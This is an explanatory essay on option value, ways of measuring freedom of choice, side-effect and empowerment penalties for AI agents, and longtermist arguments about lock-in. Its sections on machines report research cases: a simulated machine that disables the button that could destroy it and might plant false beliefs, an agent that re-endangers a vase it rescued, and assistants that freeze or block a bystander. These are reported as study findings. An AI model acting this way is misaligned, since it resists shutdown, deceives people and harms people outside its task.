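Kreps considered a person who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. He assumed that she likes any menu at least as much as every smaller menu contained in it. She may also like a combined menu better than either of the two menus that make it up, which would make no sense if she already knew what she would pick. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it for her, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't either.

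Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she were "uncertain about future tastes". We can describe her by a list of tastes she might have later, each of which gives every item a score. The value of a menu M is then the sum, over the possible tastes s, of the highest score U(x, s) that any item x in M receives:

V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with x chosen from M.

Suppose the planners of the invented welfare state think the public may come to favour either of two outlooks. Under the first, strict tests score 6, local discretion 4 and a flat payment 2. Under the second, a flat payment scores 5, local discretion 3 and strict tests 1. Keeping only strict tests available is worth 6 + 1 = 7, and keeping only a flat payment is worth 2 + 5 = 7. Keeping both is worth 6 + 5 = 11. Adding local discretion leaves the total at 11, because another option scores higher under each outlook.

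So an extra option has value only if someone with one of the tastes on the planners' list would choose it. The calculation includes no value for citizens who think local discretion is best, because the planners left their outlook off the list. Two planners who both say they want to keep options open may protect different ones because they expect different tastes or weight the same tastes differently.

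Kreps also assumes that people prefer larger menus and shows how to describe those who do, so his theorem doesn't give anyone a reason to like flexibility. It doesn't apply to people who prefer a smaller menu, for instance because they want to make a promise they cannot break. We also can't infer from a person's choices how likely she thinks each future taste is, because a likely taste that she cares little about can contribute as much to the sum as an unlikely one that she cares about a great deal.

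According to Dasgupta, Arrow used option values in 1995 to derive the desire for freedom of choice entirely from utilitarianism. Freedom of choice is central to Amartya Sen's capability approach. On this account, a utilitarian can want people to have choices because of the welfare they will get from choosing, without treating freedom as good in itself.

### What the calculations assume

Every figure above depends on payoffs that someone had to supply. The Hells Canyon study valued a day's fishing at $5 and a day's big-game hunting at $25. Krutilla and Cicchetti thought their total was too low, partly because they measured the loss by what visitors would pay to keep the canyon as it was. They could have used the compensation the public would need for losing it, which is normally larger. The choice depends on whether the public already has a claim to the canyon or has to buy it from the developer.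 This is the baseline problem again, and calculating option value can't settle it, because someone has to choose a baseline before the calculation can begin.

The probabilities matter just as much. In the forest example, the quasi-option value is 2 when the plant has a 50% chance of being useful. It is highest, at 2.4, when the chance is 40%, because the planner is then closest to indifferent between the two courses. It falls to 0.6 at 10% and 0.4 at 90%, and it is zero for someone who is certain either way. People who agree about every payoff can therefore disagree about the value of waiting.

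For waiting to have value, someone also has to find out the relevant fact and act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the research on the plant has only a one in four chance of giving an answer, the quasi-option value drops from 2 to 0.5. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that the case for delay is weaker the less we expect better information or better decisions later. Ten years of delay in deciding about AI could produce careful research, or only more of the same disagreements.

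In the model, the same person waits and later decides, and her aims don't change. Societies rarely have such continuity. If a different government will develop the forest whatever the research finds, preserving it now gives only 3 + 4 = 7, which is worse than developing it at once. Much of the longtermist case depends on whether later decision-makers will choose well.

Fisher and Hanemann point out another assumption, that the planner learns the same things whether or not she develops. This is reasonable for the wild corn, since botanists don't learn about a plant by clearing its habitat. It is less reasonable for a new technology. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers cases in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, such as the release of genetically modified organisms, and shows that the usual argument for holding back can then fail.

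Suppose instead that the planner in the forest example can find out about the plant only by developing some of the land. If she develops a tenth of it, she gets 0.4 + 2.7 = 3.1 in the first period. In the second, she gets 0.4 + 9 = 9.4 if the plant is useful, and 4 if it is not, because she then develops the rest. Her total averages 9.8, compared with 8 if she develops everything or preserves everything. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to take a small irreversible step. The state with the welfare office may be in a similar position, since it might find out how AI agents treat difficult cases only by letting them handle some. If so, it would learn more by handing over one county than by waiting two years.

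Finally, the model assumes that development is permanent but preservation can be reversed. Fisher and colleagues recognized that development is not always irreversible, because people sometimes restore land and abandoned land can return to the wild. The cheaper it is to undo a step, the weaker the reason to wait. If the planner could restore the forest for a cost of 1, developing now would give 4 + (9 + 4)/2 = 10.5, more than the 10 she gets by waiting. Similarly, the welfare state could hand over the work now and keep its 400 caseworkers so that it could take the work back, provided that they cost less than the handover gains.

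Preservation may also be irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, remarks that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only forward, and some of what a society gives up while it waits may never come back.

### One calculation, many sets of values

Economists compute option value from payoffs, so it cannot determine what a society should want. But it can be positive for people who want very different things. One citizen might hope the forest will yield a medicine, while another wants to know whether her ancestors are buried there. One may end up wanting to develop the forest when the other wants to keep it. Both can still have a positive quasi-option value today, because each might change her mind about the forest after a survey. This is the best support economics offers for the claim that open options are useful whatever one's goals.

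The agreement is limited, though. Suppose the first citizen gains 4 from development in the first period, the second gains 7, and their other payoffs match those in the example. Both have a quasi-option value of 2, but the first should want to wait and the second should want to develop now. A third citizen would keep the forest and a fourth would clear it, whatever the survey found. The survey is of no use to either of them, so their quasi-option value is zero.

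## Whether options can be counted without value judgements

Defenders of keeping options open often describe openness as a quantity. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, and Johar wants civilisation to expand its degrees of freedom. The economists' calculations don't measure this quantity neutrally, because someone has to enter payoffs first, and Kreps's theorem requires a list of possible tastes. If we could measure how many options a society has before deciding which are worth having, people with opposed ideals could at least agree on whether a policy leaves more options or fewer. Economists have looked for such a measure since around 1990. AI researchers want one too, so that they can build machines that leave people's options open without knowing what people want.

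### Three axioms and a counting rule

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
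- *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- *Independence*: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their order unchanged.

Each sounds harmless, but only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets purely by how many options they contain.

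To see why, take four options a, b, c and d. The no-choice axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The same axiom gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}, although these sets share no options. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. Monotonicity gives {a, b} ≻ {b}, and adding c to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {b, c}. Because sets of the same size tie, any set of three options therefore ranks above any set of two, and the same argument works for larger sets.

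The argument does not depend on what the options are. If the invented welfare state had to keep strict tests but could pay benefits on any day of the week, it would have seven options. If it had to pay on Mondays but could choose among strict tests, a flat payment and local discretion, it would have three. Under the counting rule, the state is freer with the seven paydays.

Pattanaik and Xu called their own result a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw it as a sort of impossibility theorem, meaning that anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable must reject at least one of the axioms.

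### The red bus and the blue bus

They suspected that independence was the problem. Suppose one town has only a train and another has only a blue bus. Neither offers any choice, so they tie. Now a red bus starts running in both towns. Under independence they still tie, although a traveller who can take a train or a bus seems to have more choice than one who can take a bus of either colour. (Pattanaik and Xu's own example had cars instead of buses.) Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, give a starker case. Someone with ten ways of walking to work has more options than someone with one way of walking and one way of cycling, but the second person has the more varied choice.

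The problem is worse for the futures of a society than for buses, because futures don't come in a ready-made list. A future with 400 caseworkers is different from one with 401. Anyone can give either of two policies the higher count by describing the world finely enough in one respect and coarsely in another. If futures vary continuously, both policies leave infinitely many open, and counting can't show which leaves more.

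One could reply that the second bus does add something. Carter (2004) argues that freedom and freedom of choice differ, and that separating them may help to settle whether similarity between options matters. One could then say that the red bus makes the traveller freer without giving her more choice. Defenders of open futures would have to say whether they want freedom or freedom of choice, and it is hard to see why anyone would put much value on a future that differs from another only in the colour of a bus.

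The more popular repair is to reward variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed a criterion that compares the ranges of two sets of options. If the options are political opinions on a scale from left to right, the range depends only on the most extreme opinions that people may express. Van Hees points out that, by this criterion, a country that allowed only the two extremes would have as much freedom of speech as one that allowed every opinion, and more than one that banned only the extreme right.

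Van Hees assumed that we are given an exact distance between any two options, and he weakened the independence axiom to take these distances into account. If two sets tie and we add the same option to both, the set further from the new option now ranks higher. If one set already ranks higher and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, that set still ranks higher after the addition. A natural measure of an option's distance from a set is its distance from the nearest member.

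This leads to a contradiction even with ordinary options. Van Hees mentions holidays in Greece that last 1, 2, 3 or 4 weeks. The sets {1} and {4} tie, since neither offers a choice.

- Add 3 to both. It is two weeks away from 1 but only one week from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. Then add 2, which is one week from the nearest member of each set. The order stays the same, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Start again and add 2 first. It is two weeks from 4 but only one week from 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. Then add 3, which is again one week from the nearest member of each. So {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

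The same two sets come out in opposite orders. Van Hees derived similar contradictions when he measured distance to the furthest member, and when he combined the distances to the nearest and furthest members. Adding up the distances to every member gives a consistent ranking, but a strange one. If someone can already take a holiday of one week or three, a two-week holiday is one week from each, so it adds a total distance of two weeks. A holiday one hour shorter than the one-week trip adds two weeks and two hours, so by this measure it would increase her freedom more. When van Hees added an axiom to stop near-copies from counting for so much, the contradictions came back.

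Van Hees does not rule out measuring diversity. He mentions rankings by other economists that avoid these contradictions, some by weakening the axioms further and some by starting from the attributes of each option. But every such ranking requires someone to judge how different two options are, or which attributes matter, and that judgement can't be derived from mathematics. A red bus and a blue bus differ in colour, mileage and driver, but we call them near-duplicates because travellers rarely care about those differences.

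For the welfare office, people would disagree about the distances between systems. A treasury official might put strict tests far from local discretion because their costs are so different. A claimant might put those two close together and a flat payment far from both, because under strict tests and local discretion alike a stranger questions her about her private life. Whoever sets the distances decides which systems are worth keeping for variety, and that is part of what the official and the claimant disagree about.

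### Counting only options worth having

Other critics, including Amartya Sen, blamed the neglect of people's preferences. The no-choice axiom implies that a person who can have only a rotten apple is as free as one who can have only a good apple. A measure could avoid this by counting only the options that somebody might reasonably choose. Gustafsson uses a similar idea in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, which sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. One is that a choice has some of this value if rational people may differ over which option is best. Both ideas need a judgement about what reasonable or rational people could want. Most of us agree about rotten apples, but we disagree about whether a reasonable person could want a society with no private property, or one under religious law, and these are the cases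 in which a society would want to know what to keep open.

Fayard and colleagues try to count options using fewer value judgements. They leave out any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none, such as hopping to work on one leg when one could walk. This works if everyone accepts the same list of respects and agrees that more of each is better, but a monk who has taken a vow of poverty, for example, would object to including income.

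There is some evidence that ordinary people judge freedom of choice by counting options. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) showed 4,902 people in ten countries pairs of health-insurance plans that covered different hospitals, each scored for staff and comfort. They asked which plan gave more freedom of choice and which was better overall. Most people answered the question about freedom as if they were counting hospitals. When one plan had an extra hospital very similar to those already covered, 73% said that plan gave more freedom, compared with 75% when the extra hospital was clearly different.

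Their answers about which plan was better were quite different. Although 55% of people said that adding a terrible hospital, with scores of 20% and 30%, gave more freedom, only 25% thought it made the plan better and 28% thought it made the plan worse. Not everyone accepted the no-choice axiom either. When each plan covered a single hospital, 42% said the plan with the much better hospital gave more freedom.

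So Pattanaik and Xu's rule may be a fair account of what many people mean by "freedom of choice". Van Hees thinks that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, not how much of it there is. That distinction doesn't help someone who recommends keeping options open, because they have to explain why the options are worth having. The people in the survey didn't think every hospital they counted was worth having.

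### Machines that keep states within reach

Computer scientists met the same problem while training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn it a numerical reward. A designer who rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path. Listing everything the agent must not break would take forever. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed instead to penalise the agent for putting states of the world out of reach. At each step it loses an amount proportional to

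d(sₜ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), summed over every state s in S.

Here S is the set of all possible states, sₜ is the current state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. R(x; s) measures how reachable s is from x, from 0 if the agent cannot get there to 1 if it certainly can. If there are ten possible states, and the agent could have reached eight of them from the baseline but can now reach only six of those eight, the penalty is 2/10 = 0.2. Gaining access to new states doesn't reduce the penalty. If the designer weights the penalty well, the agent walks round the vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

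The choice of baseline strongly affects what the agent learns to avoid, even though the formula looks neutral because it treats all states alike. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in very small simulated worlds.

If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any permanent change, including changes other people make. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer ate it.

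Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. With this baseline the agent leaves the sushi alone, but many versions of the penalty give it a reason to undo its own good work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it over the edge. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

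The third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at its latest step only. Agents with this baseline and the relative-reachability penalty behaved well in both tests. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving a car on a motorway, for example, would crash if it stopped acting. Krakovna and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem, in which the agent isn't penalised for spilling the passenger's coffee because the spill is compared with a crash.

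Lindner and colleagues also show that an agent should sometimes undo what it did. If it opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could then knock over a vase, it should shut the door behind it. The step-by-step baseline gives the agent no reason to do so, because it has already been penalized for opening the door. A good baseline would have to separate the task's intended effects from its by-products, and the designer is the one who knows which are which.

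A government that wants to know whether AI is closing off options faces the same question. It could compare the future with society as it is today, with a society that never built advanced AI, or with what would happen if officials did nothing from tomorrow on. The answers could differ as much as they did in the sushi and vase examples.

Even with the right baseline, someone has to decide how much each lost state matters. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that we often care far more about reaching some states than others, and suggest that agents could learn suitable weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of the plant's waste. The system could choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. They conclude that designers still need to specify some notion of value.

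More recent work on agents built from language models often addresses the narrower question of whether an action can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this question to Krakovna and colleagues and mentions a system that blocks an agent's actions when they are hard to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse, such as renaming a file; those that may have no exact inverse but can be compensated for, such as cancelling a customer's booking; and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Whether an exact inverse exists is mostly a question of fact, but it takes a value judgement to decide whether a refund and an apology make up for a funeral the customer missed because of the cancellation.

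### Measuring people's power to reach their goals

Relative reachability concerns what the agent itself can bring about. A related idea, *empowerment*, can apply to people. It measures how much an agent's actions influence which future state comes about. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that this measure misses some losses. If a machine replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, the agent's empowerment could stay the same because one option had replaced another, even though the change would matter to the hungry customer.

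Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure from goals instead. They want an AI system that increases people's power without forming any beliefs about what those people actually want. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over every possible goal g.

C(g) is roughly the chance that the person attains goal g if she pursues it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta), which is above 1, sets how much uncertain goals count. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so one bit is a choice between two goals she is sure to attain. When all the goals are like this, the measure is the counting rule on a logarithmic scale.

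Suppose Ana is certain to attain whichever of two goals she pursues, while Ben has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four he pursues, ignoring any goals they have already achieved. Ana's power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, whatever ζ is. Ben's is log₂(4 × 0.5^ζ) = 2 − ζ bits, which approaches Ana's score as ζ approaches 1. At ζ = 1.5 he has half a bit. At ζ = 2 he has 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain a single goal for certain and so has no choice.

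Heitzig and Potham derive the condition that ζ is above 1 from an axiom they call reliability preference, under which a person gains power when some of her chance of attaining a less attainable goal moves to a more attainable one. They argue that 2 is a natural value with appealing formal properties, but they also rightly list ζ among their "normative parameters". A young woman might prefer an even chance at any of four careers to the certainty of either of two. She and Ana could agree on every probability and still disagree about who has more power.

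The measure also depends on the list of goals. One of its axioms, neutrality, makes every goal count equally, so ruining a neighbour counts as much as feeding a child. The bus example applies here too. If someone splits the goal "go by bus" into "go by red bus" and "go by blue bus", a person who can do both scores as more powerful, though they can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and the model's level of detail could produce convenient but inaccurate results.

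To combine the power of many people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over every person.

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total depends on those with least power. Several axioms lead to this form. One is that the total doesn't depend on who holds which amount of power. Another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, provided that the stronger person doesn't end up below the weaker. A third is that adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the total. A fourth is that some losses of power are so serious that no gain to one other person can make up for them.

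If four people have one bit each and ξ = 2, each contributes 2⁻² = 0.25 to the sum, which comes to 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, she alone contributes 1, so the other three would have to contribute nothing to restore the old total, which is impossible however powerful they become. With five people, the sum starts at 1.25, and if one falls to 0 bits, the other four can outweigh her loss by each rising above 2 bits. So at this setting, no gain to three others can make up for the loss of one person's last bit of choice, but a moderate gain to four others can.

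A libertarian who thinks people may keep whatever power they acquired fairly would reject the axiom about transfers, and a utilitarian might reject the limit on trade-offs. By the standard set out earlier, these are value choices that Heitzig and Potham make openly. They say they demand strong aversion to inequality because disempowerment is their main worry. They also say that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify them.

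The predicted behaviour of a machine designed to increase people's power shows how much depends on these value judgements. In one simple model, the machine has a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working and disables the other, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. People who think that humanity must always be able to destroy its machines would say that this one had removed the most important option, even though its measure of their power went up. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain their goals.

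### One person's options against another's

Adding up power also raises the question of whose options an AI system should protect. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to someone whose power is left out of the sum. They simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that serves only the user. The three share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached.

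Yang and colleagues measured each person's empowerment by how much her next three actions reveal about the state that follows them. If everything she might do leads to the same place, the measure is zero. They then added up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with less weight on later moments, and defined her disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is that sum. The reference assistant moves at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

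They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two different objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment. The other was to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The assistant disempowered the bystander in the following shares of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
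| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that tried only to keep the user's options open reduced the bystander's options in 27 to 56% of layouts, compared with 49 to 96% for the goal-inferring assistant. Greater ability didn't always lead to more harm. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant stopped the bystander from moving so often because her movements were noise that interfered with its task. The other assistant already assumed she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

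None of the assistants aimed to harm anyone. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves at random, which would sometimes have freed her. If the baseline were no assistant, leaving the box alone would have taken nothing from her, so the baseline problem affects this measure too.

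These are tiny worlds, and the bystander never adapts or objects. But the experiment shows that the instruction "keep people's options open" is incomplete until someone specifies which people. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the others. The user reached her own goals less often. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and they note that no fact settles whom to prioritise.

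### Extinction and permanent tyranny

Defenders of open options can reasonably reply that measures that give conflicting results for buses, hospitals and welfare offices may still give the same results for catastrophes, which are what most defenders worry about.

Some sets of options can be compared without weights or distances. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) compares the menus that different rules for collective decisions give to each person. One menu offers more freedom than another if it contains everything in the other plus something else. The test usually gives no answer, because each menu has something the other lacks. Extinction is an exception because it leaves humanity only one future, which was already possible before, so it removes options without adding any.

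Someone who thinks extinction would be good can agree that it leaves fewer options and still deny that the loss matters. The comparison is neutral, but acting on it requires a value judgement.

The agreement among measures is also slightly less complete than it looks. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, every person adds a term to a sum, and a larger sum means less total power. If the dead were dropped from the sum, killing someone would raise the measured total power, and with nobody left it would be infinite. The formula makes sense only if the dead stay in the sum as people without power. Heitzig and Potham define it for a given group of people and expect very large applications to run into problems of population ethics.

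Permanent tyranny is harder to count as a loss of options than extinction is. An absolute ruler might be able to choose among as many futures as a free society could, so a measure of what "society" can still bring about might show no loss. Basteck and Lojkine remark that a dictatorship maximises freedom by their test, because no other arrangement gives everyone, including the dictator, more freedom. To condemn the dictatorship, we have to compare the dictator's gain with everyone else's loss.

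That comparison needs a value judgement, though a mild one. Suppose 100 people have one bit of power each, and then one of them gains unlimited power while the other 99 fall to zero. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, this change is a loss for any ξ above about 0.015, a value that represents very little aversion to inequality. If we added up everyone's bits instead, the change would count as a gain once the tyrant had more than 100 bits. Few people would accept simple addition after seeing that result.

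This reply can be made more general. Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule, due to the economist James Foster, that ranks one set of options above another only if every reasonable preference supports the ranking, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. A defender of keeping options open could make only the claims such a rule supports. The demand in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that humanity avoid irrecoverable mistakes comes close to this.

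But few real choices are between keeping options and losing them all. Suppose a cautious AI policy would leave four futures open, each with a 90% chance of success if society aimed for it. A bolder policy would leave eight, each with a 60% chance because the risk of something going badly wrong is greater. With ζ close to 1, the bold policy scores about 2.3 bits and the cautious one about 1.8. At ζ = 2, the cautious policy scores higher, with about 1.7 bits to the bold policy's 1.5. The ranking changes when ζ is about 1.7. Two people who accept all these probabilities and want to keep humanity's options open could therefore support opposite policies if they choose different values of ζ.

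## The longtermist case for leaving decisions to the future

Longtermists who want to keep options open argue that people alive today may soon be able to settle how the next billion years go, that we don't know enough to settle it well, and that our descendants may know more. They seldom try to count the options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2013. He saw "a great option value" in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, given how uncertain we are about our ultimate aims (quoted in Rozendal 2019, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*).

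The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The future may be vast, so it matters enormously how it goes.
2. We are unsure what is valuable.
3. Later people may know better.
4. Some steps that may soon become possible could fix the outcome for good.
5. So we should avoid those steps until we know more.

### How large the future may be

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how many lives are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century, the figure is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. If it spreads across the Milky Way and conscious digital minds are possible, the figure could be 10⁴⁵.

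Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so the largest scenarios dominate it. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average, while a 50% chance of no future lives only halves it.

Many people distrust arguments that depend on tiny chances of affecting enormous numbers of lives, so Greaves and MacAskill repeat their calculations with only 10¹⁴ future lives. They compare each project with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the lower figure, looking for asteroids and preparing for pandemics both do worse than nets. Their case then depends on AI safety work, which still saves the equivalent of 100 lives per $100. That estimate has the least evidence behind it, and they admit that they have no hard evidence for the probabilities it uses.

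The first premise also depends on a value judgement. Greaves and MacAskill give the welfare of future people the same weight as ours, and they accept that their argument would fail if later lives were discounted even modestly. At a rate of 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount, but economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of economists who specialise in the subject agreed that the rate should be zero.

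### Moral error and the long reflection

MacAskill's main evidence that we are unsure what is valuable is the history of moral mistakes. In an interview that MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still believed slavery was justified, because some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as serious. *For A Deep Reflection*, a newsletter essay, adds that if people had settled space a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people settling it today might take factory farming.

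Philosophers also disagree about questions that space settlement would make urgent. Suppose a civilisation could create a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1 on some scale. Under totalism, a population's value is its total welfare, so this population has a value of plus one trillion. Under a critical-level view, each life's contribution is the amount by which its welfare is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the same population has a value of minus one trillion. Both are leading views in population ethics, so a civilisation that followed one of them in filling a galaxy could be doing something terrible according to the other.

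We have several reasons to expect later people to make better decisions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that future people who care about moral reflection will probably be more intelligent than we are, know more about the world, have better philosophy to draw on, and have more time to think.

The *long reflection* is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) places it after humanity has secured itself against catastrophes that would destroy its long-term potential. MacAskill, who had described the idea in interviews before the book appeared, also wants people to have far better technology by then and to delay settling the stars.

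Suggested lengths for the long reflection vary widely. A summary of one interview with MacAskill mentions hundreds or thousands of years. In the interview itself, he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and in another interview MacAskill mentioned a million. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month.

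*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and it calls a thousand-year freeze on progress untenable. It predicts that AI will make far more progress in a few years on the questions such a reflection would address than people could make in a thousand. MacAskill would also use AI, to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have people make the final judgements, at least at first.

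MacAskill hopes that people with very different values will support the long reflection, because it commits them only to things that seem good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, empathy and cooperation. A believer who is certain that her scripture is true would disagree, because 10,000 years of debate might lead others away from what she believes is the truth.

Reflecting before acting has some formal support. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent who refines her values before acting does strictly better than one who acts at once. This extends the reasoning behind quasi-option value from learning facts to learning what one values. However, the proof assumes that reflection takes almost no time or effort, so it can't show that waiting centuries is worthwhile.

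Long reflection could also go wrong. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* warns that humanity might die out in the meantime, and that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas tend to go astray. An argument with twenty steps, each 95% likely to be sound, has only a 36% chance of being sound overall. This reader would rather settle space and reflect at the same time. That would give people more experience to learn from, but it is a good plan only if they can still correct their mistakes after settling.

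### How an outcome could become permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how some mistakes could become permanent through *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer, in practice, change some feature of the world, such as its values or rulers. He finds the term awkward because one of his main cases is a group of rulers who could change course but never will. He therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in when much of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run disappears.

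MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, could remove most of the particular causes that have brought down past regimes. This is his reply to sceptics who point out that no regime has ever lasted forever. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, make every police and military robot obey that AGI, and store copies in many places in case of accidents. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they had kept its goals, which MacAskill compares to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

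Other technologies could weaken the forces that normally bring change:

- Rulers die, but a digital mind need not. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.
- Children often reject their parents' values. If people can design the next generation, whether digital or biological, they can choose what it will want, and a dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal.
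- Adults change their minds. Someone who can edit her own beliefs could make her faith immune to any evidence.
- New inventions upset the existing order, but at some point there may be few left to make.
- Rivals attack or compete. They could no longer do so if one power ruled everywhere, or if defending territory became so much easier than attacking it that borders stopped moving.

Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, then uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. It is bound to lose power eventually if the risk stays at 10% in every period, but it has about an 81% chance of never losing power if the risk halves each time.

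These mechanisms might not all work as described. In a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, a reader objects that self-modification and newly designed beings would make society less stable. That seems right if people use these powers to experiment, but not if they use them to protect their existing beliefs. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. This is his personal judgement, and it implies that most of the variance would remain in 2100.

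### Delaying space settlement

Settling other star systems is a good test of the argument, because it would be enormous in scale and hard to undo. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever takes one can keep it indefinitely, and the first division of the galaxy will shape all later ones even if the owners trade. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. The decision could also come early, because MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

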